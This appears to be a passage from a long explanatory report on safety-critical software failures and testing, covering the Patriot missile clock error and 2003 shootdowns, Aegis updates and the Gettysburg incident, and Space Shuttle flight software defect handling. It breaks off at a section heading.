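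Whether the code met its requirements depends on how long they required the system to run, and Ladkin notes that GAO does not say whether they set a limit on running time. If they required 12 hours, the code met them, with a range-gate shift of about 30 per cent, and the error was in the specified limit. If they required a week, the code failed them. If they gave no running time, the testers had no figure to check against. Validation could have settled the matter easily, because the project office only had to ask battery crews how long they ran their computers. That figure is part of the system's operational profile, the pattern of inputs, loads and running times in real use.

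Even without asking anyone, testers could have found the loss of tracking by leaving a system running for 24 hours. The Army ran an endurance test after the war. Saǧlam writes that during the war the engineers tested their changes in simulation and with a live firing, but had very little time. The commander of the US Patriot crews in Israel said that the changes made in two weeks of the war would normally have taken two years.

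The warning failed because "very long" did not tell crews when to restart the computer, and the grading of problem reports can hide this kind of omission. A defect that stops a battery from tracking missiles belongs in class 1 of the five-class scale. But if restarting the computer counts as a work-around, someone could argue for class 3 and leave the correction to the next release. The lower grade makes sense only if the crews know about the work-around and when to use it. A reviewer who insisted on seeing the exact instruction to users before accepting the grade would have noticed the omission.

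The corrected version had existed since 16 February but took ten days to reach Dhahran, a delay that no check on the code could have shortened. The Army blamed the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime, while Saǧlam writes that the tapes did not have the highest delivery priority. A list showing which version each battery was running, and for how many hours, would have identified Alpha Battery as urgent. The Navy now wants faster updates for the fire control software on its Aegis ships. Faster updates address this kind of delay, but they also deliver half-finished changes sooner.

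### Whether a Patriot would have hit the Scud

With a correct clock, Alpha Battery could have tracked the Scud and fired, but it is much less certain that it would have destroyed the warhead. President Bush had claimed that Patriots intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports that the Army later lowered its claimed success rate from more than 80 per cent to 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and from 50 to 40 per cent in Israel. A specialist at the Congressional Research Service told a House committee that the Army's 1991 data would support a claim of only "one warhead kill".

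GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9 per cent of engagements. Another 16 per cent had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The Army had collected too little data to tell whether the rest missed. Saǧlam explains that where recorders were running, the system reported a kill when the interceptor reached its calculated meeting point and the radar lost contact with it. A reported kill therefore showed that the interceptor had reached that point and exploded, but not that it had destroyed anything.

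Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, went further. According to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), he concluded, largely from 140 videos by television crews, that Patriots destroyed no Scud warheads. Ordinary television is poorly suited to judging intercepts, because at 30 pictures a second an object flying at 3,750 miles per hour moves about 56 metres between pictures. But the Army had no better record with which to refute him.

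The software defect therefore deprived the soldiers in the barracks of a chance of protection, and nobody can say how large that chance was. The common statement that a rounding error killed 28 people is true only if the interceptor would have worked.

### Aircraft shot down in 2003

By the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Army had improved the Patriot and added a new interceptor, the PAC-3, which destroys its target by colliding with it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the system's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Data from other sensors was enough for the board to count eight of these engagements as successes, and it judged the ninth a probable success. The board acknowledged that these missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did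 not break up in flight.

Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members. In a third incident, a US aircrew fired on a Patriot battery they believed was an enemy one. The board often had too little data to determine the exact causes, but it identified three weaknesses. The electronic system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones worked very badly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and ships shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for every missile the Patriots engaged.

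On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Both airmen in the Tornado died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British inquiry. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the airmen didn't know about, so it did not answer the battery's challenge. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of identification. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

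The inquiry also criticised the criteria programmed into the Patriot's computer, which were very broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. This looks like a specification error, since nothing in the findings suggests that the code applied the criteria wrongly. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

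On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq as it flew back to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official summary, in which two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile. Each false report seemed to confirm the others, and the command centre ordered a launch.

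*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot for over 35 years and assessed both incidents for the Army. By his account, radar interference produced a false missile track. After the loss of the Tornado, units had begun keeping their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18. Both versions begin with a false missile track, but they differ on whether anyone decided to fire. Hawley's at least explains how the standby practice, meant to prevent a second accident, contributed to one.

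The Army was using the Patriot's software in conditions its designers had not planned for both at Dhahran, where the computer discarded a real missile, and in 2003, when it reported missiles that did not exist. Hawley traces the Patriot's automatic mode to the Safeguard system, which was built to meet a nuclear attack at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes in identification are more likely. A long endurance test would have exposed the clock error, but it would not have shown that the missile criteria were too broad. To find that, testers would have needed to run heavy friendly air traffic through the system, including aircraft with faulty identification equipment, and count the false missiles. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the campaign, so even a one-in-a-million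 error could produce several false alarms.

The Army had seen signs of this problem before. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes how, in January 1991, Patriots reacted to targets that did not exist, at a time when soldiers had no part in the decision to fire. Units later switched to a manual mode, but Hawley found that the Army still left the Gulf War with too much trust in automatic operation, and he wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers. After 2003 the Army increased oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's output. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occur in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events depart from the script and crews face situations they have not trained for.

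## Aegis: fast updates and known weaknesses in a ship's fire control software

The Army sent its corrected Patriot software to Dhahran on tape, and it arrived a day too late. During the Red Sea fighting that began in 2023, the US Navy sent some changes to its Aegis ships over communications links. The manufacturer says this happened within days of the Navy seeing the need for them. In the same period, Pentagon testers kept reporting problems with Aegis software, and in December 2024 an Aegis cruiser shot down a US Navy fighter.

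Aegis links the sensors and weapons of the Navy's Ticonderoga-class cruisers and Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, the Pentagon test office's assessment for fiscal 2025, lists the main parts, including radars, sonar, electronic warfare equipment, a 5-inch gun, the Phalanx gun for close-in defence, and launch cells for Tomahawk cruise missiles, anti-submarine rockets and several kinds of air defence missile. The main radar is the SPY-1, except on the newest destroyers. Ships can also share radar data through a network called Cooperative Engagement Capability. A cruiser usually coordinates air defence for a carrier strike group. Cruisers are better equipped for this job than any other class of ship, according to GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2024).

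### How a version reaches a ship

The Navy numbers its Aegis software by baseline. It plans a large upgrade about every four years and delivers it in increments, each built on the one before. Advanced Capability Build 16, the upgrade on most of the ships discussed here, has six planned increments: Baselines 9.2.0 to 9.2.4, and 9.3. Baseline 9.2.3 is also called Capability Package 22-1. The newest destroyers run Baseline 10. Ships in one strike group may therefore run different versions, and a test result for one version may not hold for another.

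Developers now build new versions in the Forge, the Navy's software pipeline. According to an announcement by the main contractor, Lockheed Martin, reprinted by I-Connect007, Baseline 9.C3.0 was the first version compiled there. It has a redesigned display component.

Engineers also run the software at test sites on land. *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding's article on how software contributes to military accidents, recounts GAO's 1988 finding that one such site, at Moorestown, New Jersey, could not fire missiles and tested a different version of the software from the one on the ships. The weakness of trials on test ranges was that crews could work out roughly when an attack would come and from which direction, partly because other aircraft left the area first.

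Once a ship has the software, the ship goes through Combat System Ship Qualification Trials at sea, which can include firing a missile at a target. Shephard Media's *Upgraded Aegis weapon systems proven operational on two US Navy cruisers* (2010) reports that two cruisers completed these trials after an upgrade and that the Navy found their systems fully operational.

The software also needs certification before a crew may use it in combat. Lockheed Martin's public accounts describe updates as certified but don't name the certifying body or the conditions it sets. The Navy's safety review board examines a weapon's hazards, which is a narrower question than whether the software is good enough to fight with. The Navy delays releases for some known problems but not for others. It delayed Baseline 9.2.3 to correct deficiencies found in testing, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2023 report, but it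 deployed versions of Build 16 while DOT&E was reporting continuing trouble with them.

### What the test office found

OPTEVFOR, the Navy's test command, runs the operational tests, and DOT&E approves the plans and observes. Ships already have the software by this stage. The table shows which ships tested Build 16 in each fiscal year (October to September) and when the Navy expected to finish.

| Fiscal year | Ships that tested Build 16 | Expected end of testing |
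|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gettysburg (9.2.1); McCampbell, Lenah Sutcliffe Higbee and Preble (9.2.3) | October to December 2024 |
| 2024 | Carl M. Levin (9.2.0); Winston S. Churchill (9.2.3) | Fiscal 2025 |
| 2025 | Chosin (9.2.1) | Fiscal 2027 |

Part of the delay comes from versions the Navy added to the programme. But a test report due in 2027 can't help a crew that went to sea in 2024, and the Navy may have replaced the tested version by the time the report appears.

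In all three years, DOT&E reported continuing "hardware reliability and software stability concerns" with the Aegis display system and the SPY-1 radar. Its fiscal 2023 report repeats a recommendation from the year before to find and correct the cause, so the concerns go back at least to fiscal 2022. The fiscal 2024 report makes much the same recommendation. Stability usually means how long software runs without freezing, crashing or needing a restart. The public text doesn't give the hours between failures or separate hardware faults from software ones, so readers can't tell how often a display fails.

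The fiscal 2025 assessment rates Baseline 9.2.3 "not currently operationally suitable", citing low reliability and concerns about availability. A suitable system is one that a crew can depend on and keep working. The Pentagon has classified its judgement of 9.2.3's effectiveness, meaning whether it does its job in combat. DOT&E still has too little data to judge the suitability or effectiveness of the Baseline 9 series as a whole. In March 2025, the cruiser Chosin and a destroyer tracked targets together over the shared radar network, and the exercises revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the network. Mechanical and electrical faults on Chosin then cut the test short.

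### Small changes during the Red Sea fighting

On 19 October 2023 the destroyer Carney shot down three cruise missiles launched from Yemen. The Navy's surface warfare development centre set up a round-the-clock watch to support the ships, and later moved to weekly meetings with crews and commanders. According to Navy Times, each ship sends its own account of an engagement and the data from its radars and combat system. Specialists from the centre, Navy laboratories, Johns Hopkins University and Lockheed Martin analyse them. The result is often advice to the crew, for example on how to set up the SPY radar for the Red Sea's difficult atmosphere. Meanwhile, the programme office and Lockheed Martin look for changes to make to the software.

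A process called Aegis Speed to Capability lets the Navy field a small change without waiting for the next baseline. The Abraham Lincoln carrier strike group tested some changes before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who commanded the centre, reported "a significant increase in capability" and called the counter-drone updates very successful, but for security reasons he wouldn't describe them.

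Lockheed Martin's *Three hard lessons about speed from the Red Sea*, a sponsored post, adds that crews received updates over the air and installed them themselves, and that the team had a certified update in operation "in a matter of days" after a need arose. In *Updating Navy warships at the speed of software*, a Breaking Defense opinion piece, Navy Department officials James Day and Justin Fanelli confirm the general practice, writing that the Navy now updates radar, sonar and weapons software on ships under way.

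These accounts all come from people who run or supply the process. DOT&E's public assessments cover whole baselines and don't mention the small updates, so they neither confirm nor contradict the claim that updates take days. They do show that the fast update process had not ended the stability concerns by fiscal 2025. Day and Fanelli also say that programmes now report how long an update takes to deliver and certify, how quickly a component can be replaced, and how often feedback from the fleet changes the product. A programme could do well on all three measures while its defects increased. The number of defects each update introduced, or of updates that crews had to reverse, would be a better measure of quality.

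### Running the new version beside the old one

One way to check an update without risking the ship is to run it beside the version in use. Older combat systems depended on particular computers. A virtualised system runs inside software that imitates the computer it was written for, so it can run on ordinary servers, which leaves room on the ship for a second copy, called a virtual twin. The twin receives the same radar data as the operational system and calculates its own tracks and firing solutions, but has no connection to the weapons. Engineers then compare the two sets of results.

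The Navy started with a virtualised test system aboard the cruiser Monterey that had no link to the weapons. ExecutiveGov quotes Rear Admiral Seiko Okano, then head of the programme office, on this system. The destroyer Winston S. Churchill has used a fully virtualised Aegis to control its weapons and sensors since July 2023. NAVSEA's *Virtualized Combat System Completes Critical Navy First* (2024), from the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, reports that Churchill became the first ship to intercept an air target with such a system. NAVSEA planned to extend it to six more ships and four test sites on land in 2024.

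A twin at sea is exposed to real weather, air traffic and running times, which testers at Moorestown could not fully reproduce. If the new version crashes after 60 hours, the crew loses nothing. But the twin can't show what would have happened after it fired, because it never launches a real missile. Engineers also can't tell from a difference between the versions which one is right, and they may see no difference if both have the same defect. For example, the comparison won't reveal a problem if both versions fail to display an aircraft's identification reply.

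### Changing what the radar has learned

Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) describes a still faster method, which leaves the program unchanged and updates only its weights, the numbers that determine how a machine-learning system responds to its input. Engineers set these by training the system on examples. Specialists at the company's AI centre process data downloaded from missions and produce a new weights file that helps the ship's radar separate real threats from other tracks. The company says this takes days or even hours, compared with weeks or months when the change required a software update. Its earlier post had claimed that a software update could take days, so either that speed was exceptional or the saving is smaller than it sounds.

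The company's explanation of the checks is brief. Because the system stays on the same certified baseline, it automates the testing, drawing on decades of performance data. Leaving the code alone is a good reason to expect no new coding defects. It says nothing about the new weights, which can change how the radar classifies an aircraft, and structural coverage won't help because a good file and a bad one run through the same lines of code. The natural check is to replay recorded tracks whose identity the engineers know, and compare the answers from the old and new files. Suppose that they replay 1,000 drones and 10,000 friendly aircraft (the figures are invented):

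| Result of the replay | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Drones recognised as threats | 900 | 960 |
| Friendly aircraft wrongly marked as threats | 20 | 60 |
| Correct answers overall | 98.9% | 99.1% |

The overall score rises while the number of endangered friendly aircraft triples. A release rule therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of error. The recordings need to include older threats, which the system may recognise less well after training on new ones. They should also include friendly aircraft with faulty identification equipment, like the Tornado that a Patriot shot down in 2003. Someone also has to record which weights file each ship carries, because the baseline number no longer identifies how the ship's software will behave. Lockheed Martin does not state any error limits, the size of its test set or which authority approves a file. It also wants to move the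 processing on board so that ships learn in almost real time, which would leave people ashore little time to examine new weights before a crew relied on them.

### The Gettysburg shootdown

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first hit a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Navy released its investigation, with many passages blacked out, in December 2025.

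Two systems should have identified the jets. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft answers. Link 16 is a radio network over which ships and aircraft exchange tracks and report their own positions. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators found Link 16 had been noticeably degraded for weeks, with repeated losses in the days and hours before the firing. They also found that the cruiser's IFF failed intermittently. It displayed stale information, failed to display replies in one mode, and did not match replies with tracks from the shared radar network.

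People on the ship had seen these faults but did not report them properly up the chain of command. According to Marine Corps Times, the strike group left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed. The sailors on watch that night didn't know IFF wasn't working. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working properly.

Other things went wrong around the same time. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. The Houthis, the Yemeni group the carrier's aircraft had just attacked, responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected, and commanders switched more jets to defence. The cruiser had reduced its SPY-1 coverage so that its helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. Observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew had the two remaining jets marked as "unknown" and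 then mistook them for anti-ship missiles. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

A Navy officer later told reporters that the IFF software problem was not limited to cruisers but existed "across the board", so at least one escaped defect was present across the fleet more than a year after the fast update process began. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention software. The Navy instead blames too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the strike group.

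The test office's harshest finding was about a different version of Aegis from the one Gettysburg probably had. OPTEVFOR tested Baseline 9.2.1 aboard the ship in August and September 2023, the fiscal year in which the ship completed its modernisation, according to the U.S. Navy. Texas Standard reported soon after the shootdown that the ship had the latest version of Aegis, but 9.2.3 was already on several destroyers. Gettysburg probably still had 9.2.1 at the time of the shootdown, though it could have received another version in the fifteen months after the test.

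DOT&E's wider concerns about the Baseline 9 series involved the display and the radar, while the investigators pointed to IFF and Link 16. Nothing published connects Chosin's trouble with the shared radar network to Gettysburg's, although both involved 9.2.1 and the same network, and DOT&E doesn't describe the fault on Chosin. The test findings are evidence that the Navy tolerated known weaknesses in Aegis, but they don't explain why Gettysburg fired.

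Like the Patriot's clock error, a faulty identification display has work-arounds that could lower its grade. The crew can call the aircraft by radio, ask the carrier what it sees, or hold fire longer. But the watch on Gettysburg did not know they needed a work-around.

### Whether the crew or the designers were at fault

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied correct data, showing the aircraft climbing. The inquiries that followed named human error, including stress, as the primary cause. They concluded that the crew expected an attack and interpreted the evidence to fit that expectation.

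Ding, a political scientist, thinks choices made years earlier set the crew up to fail. The display had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so during combat operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had pushed for such an indicator in the mid-1970s and recalls screaming at his boss about it. Operators may also have mistaken falling range figures for altitude.

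Another possibility involves track numbers, the labels that Aegis gives to objects on the radar. Vincennes had labelled the airliner 4474. A nearby ship, USS Sides, had labelled it 4131, and Aegis may have changed Vincennes's label to match without alerting the crew. The number 4474 then went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. When someone on Vincennes asked what 4474 was doing, the system may have correctly reported that it was descending. In that case the program worked as designed, and the error was in a specification that let a label move to another aircraft without a warning.

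Ding blames the "waterfall" method, in which developers fix the requirements, then design, build and test in sequence, so users see the system too late to change its design. Ding argues that this leads to confusing displays, undiscovered hazards, and known hazards that have become too expensive to remove. Jaffe remembers that RCA sent the Navy a specification and got a single meeting of a few hours in return. Ding also applies the argument to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and a destroyer's collision in 2017. The 153-page official report on Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

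Ding's evidence about Vincennes is good because Jaffe objected before the accident. His general claim is harder to establish. Most American military software of that period was developed with similar methods, including software that never contributed to a disaster, and a few accidents can't show how much the method raised the risk. The Red Sea updates also closely resembled what Ding recommends, with data going from crews to developers within days, yet the IFF defect remained afterwards. He could reply that small updates can't repair an old design, or that this effort concentrated on drones and missiles.

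The case for human error is stronger for Gettysburg than for Vincennes. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports the finding that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", given everything the crew could have known. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and took no part in planning that night's attack. Its crew could have learned about the IFF faults from shipmates who had already seen them. A software defect present across the fleet can't by itself explain why this ship fired.

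But the investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, and that criticism applies partly to the technology's design. A crew with seconds to decide has to rely on something, and it has little reason to doubt stale identification data unless the display also shows the data's age. The investigators concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's total risk, including the condition of its equipment.

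A simulator trial could help separate the two explanations. The Navy could put well-trained crews at Aegis consoles, let IFF fail without warning during a mixed attack, and count how many crews fire on friendly aircraft. If most did, the kind of training Gettysburg's crew lacked would not be enough.

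## The Space Shuttle flight software

The flight software of the Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, is probably the best documented attempt at defect-free releases. NASA published far more about it than the Pentagon has about Aegis. The Pentagon's public reports don't count defects, so readers can't tell whether each version of Aegis has fewer than the last. For every known fault, the Shuttle programme's database recorded the lines of code involved, how long the fault had existed and why earlier checks had missed it. Outside committees and university researchers analysed the programme's data, and an engineer who had tested the software later described the defects that could have killed a crew.

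The Shuttle was unstable in flight, so a pilot or an automatic system had to control it continuously through the software during ascent and descent. Four computers ran identical copies of the primary program, written by IBM, and compared results every 3 to 4 milliseconds so that they could exclude a faulty machine. Since a defect in that program would affect all four, a fifth computer ran a smaller backup program written by another company, Rockwell. The astronauts had to switch to the backup themselves and could not switch back. As of the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), no crew had needed the backup in flight.

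### One change through the process

In some emergencies the Shuttle had to dump propellant by firing its control jets, and stop once its acceleration in one direction passed 0.05 g. In 1982 programmers made this fixed limit a value that NASA could set for each mission. The new value was 1.61, the same limit in feet per second squared, but the program read it as 1.61 g. In such an emergency the control jets would have lost their fuel supply, and switching to the backup would not have helped. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports that the developers had inspected the change but not tested it. A crew training in a simulator exposed the mistake before the software flew.

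Ten years later, the same change would have had to pass the following checks, which the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) and Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, describe:

1. **Requirements review.** Someone proposes the change, and the groups that build and use the flight software assess its risks. A control board in NASA's Shuttle Program Office approves it and assigns it to a release. This is the best moment to ask which units the limit uses.
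2. **Design and code inspection.** At IBM, a requirements group checks that the design does what NASA intended, and the programming group checks that the code follows the design.
3. **Developer tests.** The programmers test the changed code and add it to the new release, which takes about eight months to assemble.
4. **Separate verification.** An IBM test group under different managers runs the release against its requirements. An outside contractor, Intermetrics, analyses those tests and the riskiest changes, but seldom runs tests itself.
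5. **Simulation.** NASA takes delivery, runs the software with real flight hardware in a laboratory, and trains astronauts on it. Another contractor adds the data for the mission, such as the 0.05 g limit. IBM and Rockwell staff build the same package independently and compare the two bit by bit, though they would find no difference if both had received the figure 1.61.
6. **Flight readiness review.** Managers confirm that nobody has left a critical issue open, and Intermetrics signs a statement of its own.

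A release took up to 28 months. NASA issued about one a year, so several were in progress at once.

The weakest part of this process was its treatment of requirements. The National Research Council's 1993 committee found that inspectors mostly compared one description of the software with another, such as a module's requirements with its design, and rarely checked whether the requirements were right. They also paid little attention to crew mistakes and equipment failures. In May 1992, as the orbiter Endeavour approached a satellite to repair it, the program that calculated its engine firings failed to reach an answer because it was comparing very precise figures for position and speed with less precise limits. The crew nearly abandoned the rescue before controllers on the ground sent up a usable value. The committee attributed the failure to erroneous requirements and noted that the groups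 involved all blamed one another.

### The first launch attempt

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first scheduled launch, the backup computer failed to synchronise with the other four. That autumn, John Garman, a deputy chief of software at NASA's Johnson Space Center, traced the failure to two small changes made one and two years before the launch attempt, in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981).

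The primary computers ran hundreds of short tasks in repeating cycles. When the first computer started up, it needed the current time to calculate when the cycles should begin. The computers normally used the time of the next task in their queue, which was identical in all of them and only slightly in the future. If they had read their clocks separately, tiny differences could have made them act in different cycles. But the first computer's queue was supposed to be empty at start-up, and in that case it read its clock.

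About two years before the launch, programmers replaced some start-up code with a shared subroutine. The subroutine contained a short delay, which put an entry in the queue, so the first computer no longer read its clock. This did no harm at first because the entry was so close to the true time. A year later, programmers lengthened the delay slightly to prevent an unrelated overload. From then on, in about one start-up in 67, the calculated starting time appeared to be in the past, and the operating system moved nearly every task to the next cycle.

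A few tasks got their timing another way and stayed on schedule, so their requests for data seemed to the backup computer to arrive one cycle early. To protect the backup from faults in the primary software, its designers had made it ignore any data channel with unexpected requests. It therefore stopped reading two of the four main groups of channels. Technicians had switched on the first computer 30 hours before the scheduled launch, and that start had a 1-in-67 chance of causing the problem. Restarting cleared it, and the Shuttle flew on 12 April. Engineers found the full explanation about eight hours after lift-off.

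As with the Patriot's clock, each change looked harmless to the people making it. Garman thought that no analysis tool of the time could have linked a delay in one routine to a calculation in another. Tests might have exposed the defect, but testers would have needed about 200 full start-ups for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, and most simulations skipped the full start-up to save money. One laboratory apparently did see it, four months before the flight, but nobody followed it up. Garman writes that testers who see such a problem are tempted to try again and, if it doesn't return, to blame the laboratory equipment.

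### Asking why every check missed it

IBM's team had a fixed procedure for handling faults. According to the National Research Council's 1996 case study, the team removed each fault, identified its root cause, corrected the weakness in the process that had let it through, and then searched the rest of the program for similar faults.

A defect that IBM's developers found in April 1986 shows how detailed this could be. Astronauts could type a two-digit number to reconfigure part of the equipment that moves the wings' and tail's control surfaces. If the number was invalid, the program displayed an error message, as it should, but then used the number anyway and overwrote unrelated parts of its memory. Orr's record of the analysis covers every check:

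- **How it entered:** the programmer left out a pair of statements that group instructions together, although the design chart showed them.
- **Why the code inspection missed it:** the passage was two and a half pages long and full of similar groups, so the omission was hard to see.
- **Why the developer's test missed it:** the tests took both branches of each decision, but the testers recorded results only inside the module and the damage was outside it.
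- **Why verification missed it:** the testers entered valid and invalid numbers and checked the display, which was correct.

Recording changes to memory outside the module would have helped. A higher coverage target would not have, because the developer's test would already have scored well on structural coverage.

The search for similar faults was the most ambitious step and depended heavily on judgement. In September 1981, the next crew was practising an emergency landing in Spain when all four primary computers froze in the simulator. An operation that needed several passes through the code had restarted before finishing, and the program had jumped to an arbitrary place in memory. IBM then audited all such "multipass" code to check what would happen if an operation stopped early, restarted or ran late.

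The audit missed a defect involving the valves that supply propellant to the control jets. The defect predated the first flight, and when IBM found it in 1986, the team asked why the audit had missed it. Orr reports that the audit method was sound and that the analyst had probably looked at the right variable. But the requirements for moving from one kind of emergency to another were confusing, and the analyst seems to have dismissed the dangerous sequence as impossible. By 1986, IBM had added the multipass questions to its ordinary inspections and had started inspecting requirements for gaps.

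### Defects that could have killed a crew

Orr lists seven software defects, each present during a flight or launch attempt, that he judges could have destroyed the Shuttle.

| What would have gone wrong | What would have triggered it | How people found it |
|---|---|---|
| All four primary computers freeze | A third engine fails about a second after the second | Astronauts in a simulator, 1981 |
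| Commands to release the boosters have the wrong timing | Two pieces of code run in the same cycle | Engineers' concern, then a hardware test, 1984 |
| Control jets lose their propellant | A second engine fails within 1.5 seconds of a valve operation starting | IBM, preparing a later version, 1986 |
| The program overwrites its own memory | An astronaut types an invalid number | IBM developers, 1986 |
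| Ascent and landing code run together | The engines stop within a certain range of speeds | IBM verification tests, 1986 |
| Computers drop out during a reconfiguration | Equipment faults coincide with a brief gap in timing | Simulator, 1986 |
| The remaining engines don't get the right power command | An engine fails within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition | A subcontractor reading the code, 1988 |

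The second was by far the most likely to happen. Orr puts its odds at 1 in 6. It was in the software on 26 June 1984, when Discovery shut down its engines six seconds before lift-off for another reason. IBM raised a concern about the timing a month later. Most people expected the hardware to handle it, but someone asked for a test, and the hardware failed it just before the next launch attempt. NASA stopped the countdown and corrected the software. Orr puts the odds of the engine failure in the last row at about 1 in 100,000, so it could easily never have happened in the Shuttle's 135 flights.

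Five of the seven defects were found after the loss of Challenger in January 1986. Software played no part in the accident, but the fleet was grounded for more than two years, and NASA and its contractors used the time to search for old defects. The primary program still contained more than 300 errors of all kinds, which were found over the next 25 years. After flights resumed, nobody found another defect of this deadly kind in software that had already flown.

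Computer time was also short during early testing. Before the first flight, Orr had to check a calibration that took 18 hours to simulate, but he got only three hours each weekend, so one run took six or seven weeks. The equipment could run three tests at once with one flight computer each, or one test with three computers. After new flight computers arrived in 1991, it could run six tests of either kind at once.

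In estimates cited by Orr, NASA put the chance of losing the crew and vehicle at 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. It put the chance of a catastrophic software error during ascent at 1 in 600 and 1 in 4,400 respectively, although the 1 in 600 figure counts only cases in which the ejection seats also fail. Software therefore accounted for about 2 per cent of the risk at both dates, as it became safer at roughly the same rate as the rest of the Shuttle.

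### What NASA allowed to fly

NASA graded problems on a five-class scale much like the military one, but with a stricter definition of severity 1. That class included any problem that could cause loss of control, an explosion or a similar hazard in any permitted situation, however unlikely. NASA required corrections for severity 1 and 2 problems, but not for severity 3 problems, which crews could work around.

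NASA also used a class called 1N for problems with severity 1 consequences that it did not expect to arise. A problem was classed as 1N if reasonable, established procedures kept crews out of the dangerous situation, or if it required more equipment failures than the system was required to survive. One example was a loss of control that could happen only with four separate failures. If crews could avoid the danger only by doing something unusual, the problem stayed in severity 1.

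In its statistics, NASA grouped 1N problems with severity 3, so a report of no open severity 1 problems could leave out some that would kill a crew if a procedure failed. This is defensible when everyone follows the procedure, as astronauts train for months to do, but it makes the grade depend on an assumption about the users. The Patriot officials assumed short running times, and under that assumption the clock error would have looked like a 1N.

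NASA usually dealt with severity 3 problems by issuing a waiver, a formal decision to fly with the problem, and a note telling crews about it. It left minor defects alone because any change to a module could introduce a worse one. Programmers would not even correct a mistyped comment until they had to change the module for something more important. Zelkowitz and Rus analysed the issues that the independent contractor had recorded since 1988. In mid-1999, 312 of 773 were still open, and some issues had taken more than eight years to close. Most were trivial, and many of the rest were doubts that might not prove to be defects. Two were severity 1 and dated from the early 1990s. Both concerned the backup program, whose requirements lacked some of the details about aborting a mission that were in the primary program's requirements. NASA closed both soon after the analysis.

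A version could fly with hundreds of recorded imperfections as long as managers judged that none threatened the crew or the mission. But the 1993 committee found that the programme could accept a hazard of the highest class without any evaluation by the software control board or the local safety office. The Shuttle as a whole had a similar problem. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, a Space.com article, reports that most of the waivers NASA had in 2003 dated from a purge after the Challenger accident. A review team had warned that the number of waivers and the way NASA approved them hid the accepted risks from the managers who decided on launches.

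### One error per version?

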